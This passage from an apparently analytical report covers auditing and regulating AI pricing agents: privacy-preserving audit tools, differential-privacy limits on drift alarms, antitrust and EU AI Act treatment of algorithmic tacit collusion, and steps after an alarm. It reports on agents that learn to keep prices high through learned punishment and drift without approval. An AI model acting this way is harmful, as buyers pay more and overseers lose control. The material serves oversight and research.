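|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms | A code replaces each name | The whole history attached to each code |
| Aggregation | The firm releases only totals or averages | Small groups |
| Secure room | The auditor reads records on site and takes away only approved results | All the records, to the people in the room |
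| Tests inside the firm | The auditor sends a program and the firm returns the result | The test itself, which the firm can study |
| Confidential computing | A protected chip runs an agreed program on encrypted records | The records, if someone defeats the chip's protection |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The firm proves a statement about records it keeps secret | The truth of the statement |
| Differential privacy | The firm adds random noise to each result | Facts about the whole group, such as the average price |

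Aggregation fails to hide individual figures when others can subtract what they already know. If a market has two sellers of equal size and a regulator publishes an average price of 1.60, the seller that charged 1.50 knows that its rival charged 1.70. Workers can be exposed in the same way. Suppose ten managers together overrule an agent 60 times a week, and the total falls to 45 after one of them leaves. If the others behaved as before, the manager who left accounted for 15 of the weekly overrides.

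Running tests inside the firm keeps the records there, but the firm could choose which records to test. Confidential computing reduces this problem. The chip decrypts the records only inside a sealed area of memory and signs a statement of which program it ran. The firm can check that the program releases only the agreed result, and the auditor can check that the firm didn't alter the program. But in 2025 researchers extracted secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost under $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a firm has if the audit runs in its own data centre, so a machine run by a third party would be safer.

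A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The firm first publishes a commitment, a code that, like the hashes described earlier, fixes its records or model without revealing them. It then produces a proof of a claim, for example that the committed model set yesterday's prices or that the average prices for two groups differ by less than 1 percent. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model or the prices.

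The difficulty is that the proofs take a lot of computing. zkLLM, a system that Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter language model. That is practical for an agent that sets one price an hour, but for a website that quotes a million prices a day, one day's proofs would take a single machine about 28 years. An auditor could instead wait until the firm has committed to all its decisions, then ask for proofs of 50 chosen at random.

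Neither kind of technology can verify that the original records were true. A firm that enters a false cost can still produce a valid proof that its agent responded to that cost, so the auditor also needs outside evidence such as invoices.

### Clio and its successors

AI companies face the same problem with their own users. Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024 to learn how people use its Claude models without staff reading their conversations. One language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and another model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a final model checks the descriptions for private information. Analysts see only the groups that remain.

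An analyst could use Clio's results to look for drift. If the share of conversations about refunds doubled after an update, Clio might show this without revealing any one customer's complaint. It can also find misuse that reviewers miss when they read conversations individually. Anthropic used it to discover a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. But small groups of conversations are removed to protect privacy, so a problem that affects only five people may not appear in the results. Rao and colleagues quote Clio's developers on this "privacy vs. granularity trade-off".

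Clio's protections depend on language models following instructions, so they have no mathematical guarantee. In 2026, Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai, Emiliano De Cristofaro and Peter Kairouz tested a system of this kind on invented medical conversations. They found that someone who already knew a little about a person could sometimes learn more from the published summaries, and that the final check by a language model missed serious leaks. The tests show that a summary without names is not necessarily anonymous, but they used a deliberate attack on artificial data, so they don't measure how much Clio has leaked in practice.

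Urania, which Google researchers presented in 2025, replaces the weakest steps with differential privacy. It adds noise when it forms the groups and when it counts keywords, and writes its descriptions from those keywords instead of the conversations. As a result, no single conversation can affect the output much, but the output is less detailed, especially about unusual topics. Google has also combined differential privacy with confidential computing in its Recorder app for phones. A language model sorts transcripts by topic inside protected hardware, and only noisy totals leave that hardware.

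### What noise does to a drift alarm

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result:

probability with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability with different data for that person

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When ε is 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of a result by at most about 10.5 percent. A common method is to add a random number, usually near zero but occasionally large, drawn from the Laplace distribution.

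Suppose prices lie between 0 and 100, and a firm releases the average price of 1,000 sales each day. Changing one sale can move that average by at most 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1. With a privacy parameter (ε) of 0.1, Laplace noise therefore needs a scale of 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1, which gives it a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

If the daily average normally varies by 1 and an update raises it by 1, the change is one standard deviation without noise. With noise, it becomes

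1 ÷ √(1² + 1.41²) = 0.58 standard deviations

The table applies the cumulative-sum chart to several sales volumes. The delays are approximate because the calculation treats the noise as normally distributed.

| Sales a day | Standard deviation of the noise | Apparent size of the change | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.1 | 0.07 | More than a year |
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 0.58 | 28 days |
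| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 10.5 days |
| 100,000 | 0.014 | 1.00 | 10.4 days |

A large marketplace can therefore have strong privacy with almost no loss of detection, while a shop with 1,000 sales a day waits nearly three times as long for an alarm. Adjusting the chart to detect the smaller apparent change would shorten the 28-day wait only to about 25 days.

The shop would gain much more by narrowing the range. If it sells one product and no reasonable price falls outside 40 to 60, the noise falls by a factor of five, to 0.28, and the apparent change rises to 0.96. But the program has to count any price above 60 as 60, so it would understate an extreme overcharge. The shop also has to choose the range without looking at the confidential prices, or the range could reveal something about them.

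None of this protects the firm's own secrets. The noise hides one customer's purchase but leaves the average price accurate, and a rival might want that figure. A regulator would still have to restrict who sees the release or delay its publication.

### A budget that runs out

Each additional release about the same people reveals a little more about them. Someone who averages many noisy answers can cancel most of the noise. In the simplest accounting, the privacy parameters add up:

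total ε = ε of the first release + ε of the second + …

For a customer who buys one item every day, 30 daily releases at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 3, and a year of them to 36.5. At 3, one person's data could make a result 20 times more likely, and at 36.5 the guarantee is practically worthless. A customer who buys only once appears in only one daily average, so the other releases add nothing to that customer's privacy loss. The firm therefore has to decide whether to protect each purchase separately or all of a customer's purchases together.

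Suppose it promises regular customers a total of 1 for the whole year. Each day's share is 1 ÷ 365, or about 0.0027. With 100,000 sales a day, the noise rises from 0.014 to 0.52, and the change of 1 still appears as 0.89 standard deviations. With 1,000 sales a day, the noise has a standard deviation of about 52, which hides the change. More refined accounting reduces the noise somewhat when there are many releases, but it adds a very small chance that the stated limit doesn't hold.

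Publishing less often also reduces noise. Seven daily averages at 0.1 each use a total privacy budget of 0.7. If the shop with 1,000 sales a day released one weekly average at 0.7, the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.53 for the average of the seven daily figures. But an investigator would learn nothing about Monday's update until the end of the week. The cumulative-sum chart uses none of the budget because it works with figures the firm has already released.

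### Why small groups lose most

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 daily sales are to customers in a remote town, and an update raises their prices by 10. The overall average rises by only 0.2, which is hard to notice even without noise. An auditor would normally look at the town separately. But one sale can move an average of 20 sales by up to 5, so with a privacy parameter of 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 71. Detecting the increase would take roughly a year of daily releases, and by then regular customers' privacy budget would have run out.

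In a market 100 times as large, the same town would have 2,000 sales a day and the noise would fall to 0.71, so an increase of 10 would be obvious on the first day. Noise therefore harms detection most for small groups, whatever their share of the market.

Differential privacy deliberately limits what anyone can learn about one person from the results, including whether the agent overcharged that person. A case with a single victim therefore has to be found another way, for example through a complaint or a donated receipt.

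### Collecting more or collecting less

One argument for keeping more records is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. The German authority collected its fuel data for another purpose, but years later the data helped researchers date the arrival of pricing software. Detailed records also reveal failures that averages hide. Noori and colleagues used MedLog to study a model that warns of deterioration in intensive-care patients. The longer a patient had gone without a laboratory test, the lower the risk the model estimated, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The researchers had to link each prediction to what later happened to that patient to find this.

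The argument for collecting less is that once records exist, a thief can steal them, a court can order their disclosure, and a regulator can find new uses for them. ChatGPT's users had no reason to expect that a newspaper's lawsuit would stop OpenAI from deleting their conversations. Extra detail is also often unnecessary. In the same hospital, 16.5 percent of the model's alarms came within an hour of a patient's admission, when doctors were already paying close attention. The hospital then stopped sending doctors alarms from that first hour. It needed the times of the alarms to discover the pattern, but not the patients' names.

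Both sides could accept much of a tiered design, in which routine monitoring uses few details and an alarm opens up more.

| Records | Who can see them | When | How long the firm keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily averages, number of sales, model version | Auditor or regulator | Always | Several years |
| Individual decisions, with codes for customers and staff | Auditor, in a secure room | After an alarm, or in a random sample | Six months |
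| Names, source code, reasoning traces | Named investigators | On a written request with reasons | Until the inquiry ends, or under the normal deletion rule |

MedLog has a simpler version of this design. It keeps compact records for routine use, and a hospital can capture detailed traces at random, when the risk is high, or after a major update. Starting detailed capture when a drift alarm goes off would be too late, because the investigator also needs decisions from before the change. The firm should instead keep recent decisions for a limited time and suspend deletion after an alarm.

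The firm has to keep the customer records behind the routine figures for longer than the detection delay. With the markups from the earlier example, 60 days would usually be enough to detect a change of 2 cents but too short for a change of half a cent. Adding privacy noise to the routine figures lengthens the delay, so the firm may have to keep the records for longer.

Escalation can also save part of the privacy budget. The firm's program can add noise to a 30-day sum and report only whether it exceeds a threshold, instead of releasing an average every day. With the sparse vector technique, all the "no" answers and the first "yes" share one fixed budget. For 100,000 sales a day and a yearly privacy budget of 1, the noise in each 30-day sum would have a standard deviation of about 0.17, compared with about 2.8 if the firm used the same budget to release daily averages and then summed them.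 The drawback is that the regulator sees no figures before the alarm and needs a new budget after it.

False alarms also reduce privacy. At the false-alarm rate calculated earlier for 1,000 unchanged agents, an authority would open detailed records about twice a day without good reason. It could do so less often by first asking the firm for an explanation or an internal test, and opening customer-level records only if the change remained unexplained.

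Auditors can sometimes trade one kind of exposure for another. In the lie-detection experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a view of one hidden layer made up for thousands of missing transcripts. More access to the model could therefore protect many users' privacy, but it would expose more of the firm's secrets. For comparisons of average prices, data from more users can instead make up for less access to the model.

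Tiers help least with harms that never set off an alarm. The 20 overcharged customers in the remote town would probably go unnoticed in the daily averages. If an auditor also inspected a random 1 percent of the 1,000 daily sales, one of the overcharged sales would turn up about every five days. To recognise the overcharge, the auditor would need the customer's location, which is one of the details that would be left out in order to collect less data.

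## Is detected drift a breach, and what can be ordered?

A drift alarm compares an agent with its own past, so it doesn't test whether the firm's conduct broke a legal rule, as a court would. In the simulated market, a seller whose agent has raised its price from 1.47 to 1.70 sets off an alarm, but a seller that has charged 1.70 since its first day does not. Buyers pay the same in both cases, and competition law treats the two sellers alike. Liability usually depends on how they came to charge that price.

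### High prices without an agreement

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. If two retailers' agents each learn to charge 1.70 and the firms have never communicated about prices, there is generally no agreement to punish. In the 1993 Brooke Group case, the Supreme Court called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful". A single firm may also charge a monopoly price, as long as it did not win or protect its monopoly by unfairly excluding rivals.

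Hartline and colleagues trace this rule to two practical problems. Courts find it hard to distinguish coordination from a firm simply allowing for its rivals' likely reactions. They also have no workable way to make a firm ignore its rivals, as Judge Breyer pointed out. In 1939 and 1946 the Supreme Court found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement, but later rulings have applied a stricter test for collusion.

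The argument about remedies is weaker for software, because a court could order a firm to remove its rival's past prices from its agent's inputs, and an auditor could check that it did. But that order might achieve little. The Q-learning agents that Hartline, Wang and Zhang tested had no memory of past prices, and most runs still ended with high prices.

Firms rarely write down a conspiracy, so courts may infer one from parallel prices plus other evidence, called "plus factors", that tends to rule out independent action. These include a motive to collude, conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same, and signs of an actual understanding, such as meetings or exchanged price lists.

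Most evidence from an audit of a pricing agent is weak in this way. High calibrated regret shows that a seller turned down profit, apparently against its own interest, but a firm acting alone would do the same if undercutting would start a price war. A motive to collude is easy to find in any market with few sellers. Traces of an understanding between sellers would be the most persuasive evidence, but an agent that drifts by itself leaves none. An investigator should therefore look for human decisions around the date of the change, such as an instruction to follow a named rival, or an email in which a supplier promises that the rival will use the same software.

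Competitors do not breach antitrust law merely by using the same supplier. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, because the licences did not restrict how the hotels competed. The RealPage case differed because the government alleged that landlords shared confidential data through the software.

### Outright bans and weighing of effects

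American courts judge restraints of trade in two ways. Under the per se rule, some conduct, such as price-fixing between competitors, is illegal whatever its effects. Under the rule of reason, courts examine the conduct's purpose and its effects in its market. Both tests apply only where there is an agreement, so neither makes ordinary drift illegal today.

Hartline and colleagues use the same two labels to sort proposals for new rules on pricing algorithms. The table below follows their classification, except for the rows on drift alarms and strategy graphs, which they do not cover.

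| Audit result | Rule it could support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm on prices or markups | Neither | It shows a change, not a forbidden one |
| High calibrated regret, cost known | Outright ban | The limit is numerical and the same for everyone |
| Regret that depends on a disputed cost | Weighing of effects | The auditor must first decide which costs are reasonable |
| Frozen copy fails a published set of tests | Outright ban | Every firm faces the same questions and pass mark |
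| Frozen copy gives suspicious answers to questions written for its market | Weighing of effects | An expert has to interpret them |
| No machine-checked proof that the algorithm meets a specification | Outright ban | The proof is either valid or missing |
| Experts find worrying source code | Weighing of effects | The meaning of the code depends on the market |
| Funnel in a strategy graph | Neither | It has no cutoff and also appears at low prices |

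An outright ban is cheaper to enforce, but it needs a test that rarely flags competitive sellers. The test in the earlier example would not qualify, because it flagged more than twice as many competitive agents as collusive ones.

The regret audit suits drift in that it measures the regret of one particular run, not of the algorithm in general, so a firm could not defend itself by showing that its agent usually competes. Hartline and colleagues also list a preventive rule that Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner proposed in 2023. Each seller would attach a monitoring program, or "pricing wrapper", that keeps the combined system's regret low.

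### State laws on pricing software

States and cities have mostly banned particular uses of data or software. San Francisco acted first, in 2024, with an ordinance that covers only rent-setting software that uses competitors' non-public data. Hartline and colleagues incorrectly describe it as a ban on all algorithmic rent-setting.

| Law | In effect from | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California, Assembly Bill 325 | January 2026 | No use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and no coercing others to adopt its recommended prices |
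| New York, rent-setting law | December 2025 | No setting of rents on the recommendations of software that combines data from two or more landlords |
| New York, Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | November 2025 | Sellers must tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price |
| Connecticut, rent-setting provisions of House Bill 8002 | January 2026 | No setting of rents with software that uses competitors' non-public data |
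| Maryland, law on grocery prices | 2026 | Food retailers and delivery services may not use a shopper's personal data to charge that shopper more, with some exceptions |

California's law applies to all industries. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more persons, that draws on competitors' data, public or not, to influence prices. An agent that one retailer builds for itself is outside this definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers agents that two retailers build on the same language model when both feed it rivals' prices.

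The California law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because a plaintiff only has to describe a plausible conspiracy and does not have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. This helps a plaintiff whose main evidence is that two agents changed in the same week, but the plaintiff still has to prove the conspiracy at trial. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million.

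New York's rent law goes further, because a landlord can break it by knowingly or recklessly following the software's recommendations, even without a separate agreement with other landlords. RealPage sued to block the law before it took effect.

None of these laws limits the price itself. Software that uses only permitted data can legally raise rents, while using other data can be illegal even if rents fall. A price alarm therefore mainly gives investigators a reason to check the agent's inputs. Drift alone seems most likely to break Maryland's law, because a grocery agent with access to purchase histories could learn to charge loyal customers more without anyone at the shop deciding to do so.

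### Tacit coordination in EU law

EU law also allows a firm to watch its rivals and adapt its prices. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of cooperation. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1993 that parallel prices prove such a practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. Lexgo's *Agentic AI the next antitrust frontier* points out that authorities have long struggled to separate lawful parallel conduct from illegal price signalling.

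A company's liability can depend on whether it knew what its shared software was doing. In the Eturas case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on their discounts. The Court of Justice allowed judges to presume that agencies that knew of the message had colluded, unless they distanced themselves from it. A retailer could be in a similar position if it left its agent running after the supplier announced an update that would keep all clients' prices up.

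Article 102 bans the abuse of a dominant position and does not require an agreement. Several firms can hold a dominant position jointly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on September 3, explain how tacit coordination can create such a joint position. The Commission admits that it has rarely enforced Article 102 on this basis, but expects that algorithms may lead to more findings of joint dominance.

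| Factor | Evidence an audit could supply |
|---|---|
| The firms can reach a common understanding of how to coordinate | Prices that settle at the same level |
| Each firm can see whether the others keep to it | Rivals' prices among the agent's inputs |
| A firm would gain nothing by departing from it | A frozen copy that answers a price cut with a cut of its own |
| Outside competitors and customers cannot upset it | Few lost sales after a price increase |

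Algorithms affect some of these factors directly. According to the European Commission, software from platforms or other third parties can help even dissimilar firms coordinate, and AI can make rivals' conduct visible in otherwise opaque markets.

The dispute over Calvano's experiment matters legally because departing from the high price must be unprofitable for collective dominance to exist. Agents that keep prices high through learned punishment could meet this requirement. But if the agents merely stopped exploring too early, a seller could profit by undercutting, and the case for collective dominance would fail even though buyers pay just as much. The Commission does not have to prove that anyone retaliated. A credible deterrent is enough, and the prospect of a return to normal competition can be one. The agents described earlier that charge 1.92 until somebody undercuts, and 1.47 from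 then on, could therefore satisfy the test even if their logs contain no price war.

Dominance is a breach only if the firms abuse it, and the guidelines cover only abuses that exclude competitors. Their tests for dominance also apply to excessive pricing, but the guidelines don't explain when a price becomes excessive. Excessive-pricing cases have usually involved large overcharges. The drug company Aspen agreed to cut the prices of six cancer medicines by an average of 73 percent to end one such case in 2021. In the simulated market, even the monopoly price is only 31 percent above the competitive one. An overcharge of that size would be hard to condemn as excessive, even though the Commission does not generally have to prove that a firm intended an abuse.

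Some authorities can order remedies without finding a breach. Since 2023, Germany's Bundeskartellamt has been able to do so after a sector inquiry if it finds a significant and continuing disruption of competition. It opened its first case under this power in 2025, on wholesale fuel. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has a similar power. For agents that keep prices high without an agreement, these powers fit better than a search for wrongdoing because they let the authority change how the market works.

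### The French opinion on AI agents

*Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, deals mainly with assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini and their future use in online shopping, but it also considers collusion between AI agents. Companies that responded to the authority's consultation thought collusion would become a risk if agents set prices for shops and negotiated them for buyers. Shops' prices could then align tacitly if only a few different agents were in use. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026.

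The Autorité de la concurrence concluded that this cannot happen yet because agents cannot negotiate or truly represent a buyer in a purchase. That is reasonable for shopping assistants, which could not complete purchases in France when it wrote the opinion. It is less reassuring about sellers' own pricing software, which does not need to negotiate with anyone and was already widespread at German petrol stations years earlier.

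The authority recommends making full use of existing rules first, then issuing non-binding guidance if something more specific is needed. It recommends that any new legislation be made at EU level. It cites the European Commission's case against Meta over rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp as evidence that existing powers can work quickly. The Commission opened the case in December 2025 and ordered interim measures in June 2026. That is fast for competition law, but an agent that changes its price every hour would set more than 4,000 prices between those dates.

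### When a changed system needs a new assessment

Once the EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk uses apply, a provider must show in a conformity assessment before release that its system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

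Suppose an insurer uses an agent to set life insurance premiums. If the provider's documents describe a monthly retraining and limit its effects, the retraining needs no new assessment. The agent does need one if the provider replaces the underlying model without having planned to and accuracy falls below the declared level. If the insurer itself makes a substantial modification, it takes on the provider's duties.

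Article 43 exempts changes to a learning system from a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The original assessment has already covered these changes. Without the exemption, a system that learned every night would need a new assessment each time.

Unplanned drift is hard to classify under this scheme. Nannini and colleagues place it at the boundary between anticipated adaptation and substantial modification. A model replacement happens on a known date and somebody approves it, but when an agent gradually fills its notes with warnings about price wars, the change has no single date and nobody has approved it. Each new note may be harmless, even if a year of them takes the agent outside the limits of its assessment. If a rival's conduct caused the change in behaviour, it is also doubtful whether the system itself has changed.

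A provider could try to avoid the problem by writing a vague plan, such as one that says the agent "adapts to market conditions". Such a plan would cover almost any drift and defeat the purpose of the exemption. A useful plan would state which inputs may change the agent's behaviour and how far premiums may move for the same customer.

An authority can act without settling this question. Article 20 requires the provider to correct a system that no longer complies, whatever the cause. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a risky system in breach can order its correction, withdrawal or recall, generally within 15 working days.

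### Change plans for medical devices

US law on medical devices has a more developed version of the planned change. Since December 2022 a manufacturer has been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's guidance asks for three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making and testing it, including the data, the retraining method and the results it must achieve
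- an assessment of its benefits and risks

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners if the program still finds at least 95 percent of strokes in a fixed test set. An update that finds 96 percent can go out without a new application, but one that finds 93 percent cannot go out under the plan. A use that the plan does not mention, such as detecting tumours, would need a new application.

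The AI Act's exemption follows the same logic but leaves more of the detail to the provider and future standards. Neither system solves the problem of unplanned drift, because a plan authorises only intended changes. A stroke program can get worse without any software change if hospitals start to admit different patients. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure such changes in real use.

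A plan gives investigators an approved baseline and a stated tolerance, which most pricing agents lack. But a plan would be harder to write for a pricing agent, because doctors can eventually establish whether a patient had a stroke, while the correct price depends on what rivals charge. The plan would have to limit the agent's responses, for example by requiring a price between 1.45 and 1.50 whenever its cost is 1.00 and its rival charges 1.47.

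### Responding to one alarm

Suppose a seller's agent charged 1.47 during the approved period and now charges 1.60. Its rival has also raised its price from 1.47 to 1.60, and both sellers' unit costs have risen from 1.00 to 1.05. In competition cases, the authority or plaintiff bears the burden of proving a breach throughout, but at several steps the firm has to produce evidence or risk losing the argument.

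| Step | In the example | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | Stop deletion, and copy the agent with its notes and settings | The firm must keep relevant evidence; an opponent who alleges destruction must prove it |
| Rule out cost and demand | Calculate the competitive price at the new cost, 1.52 | The firm supplies invoices and sales; the authority must show that they do not explain the price |
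| Replay the earlier version | Give the old copy today's inputs; it charges 1.55 | Whoever relies on the replay must show that the copy is authentic |
| Limit or roll back | Cap the price, or restore the old version | The firm may act on suspicion; an authority must justify an order |
| Re-test | Repeat the replay, then monitor against the original baseline | The firm, if an order or settlement requires proof; otherwise the authority must prove any new breach |

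Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request, so a missing log hurts the provider. In a competition case, it may hurt the authority instead. American courts can instruct a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the firm, but only if it destroyed them intentionally. Routine overwriting of an agent's notes would not normally meet that condition.

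The firm should copy the agent before rolling it back, because restoring the old version may erase the notes that caused the change. It should also keep the rejected version so that an auditor can later test how that version would have responded to a price cut.

Higher costs explain about 5 cents of the 13-cent increase. (If buyers had instead become willing to pay 5 cents more for both products, the competitive price would have risen by only about half a cent.) The agent's old version would have added about 3 cents in response to the rival's higher price. The remaining 5 cents come from the agent's changed policy. Some of the 3 cents may also be due to the agent, if the rival raised its price in response to the agent's.

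To check this, the firm would need its rival's records, and it must not ask for them. Contacting the rival to compare agents, or to agree that both firms will roll back, could create an agreement where none existed before. A competition authority can question both firms separately and put their timestamps in order.

A cap stops further price increases immediately. The firm should set it independently and keep it confidential, because a published cap of 1.55 could become the price every seller aims for. Restoring the old version removes the changed policy, but also any harmless improvements made since. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the firm may have to set prices by hand.

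An authority must meet a higher standard to impose such limits before its investigation ends. In the EU, the Commission must find a breach likely at first sight and show an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. An American court weighs similar considerations before granting a preliminary injunction. A drift alarm would not meet either test without evidence of an agreement or an abuse.

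After the rollback, the replay should again give 1.55 for the same inputs. The firm then has to monitor the live agent long enough to detect any remaining drift, which can take months if that drift is small.
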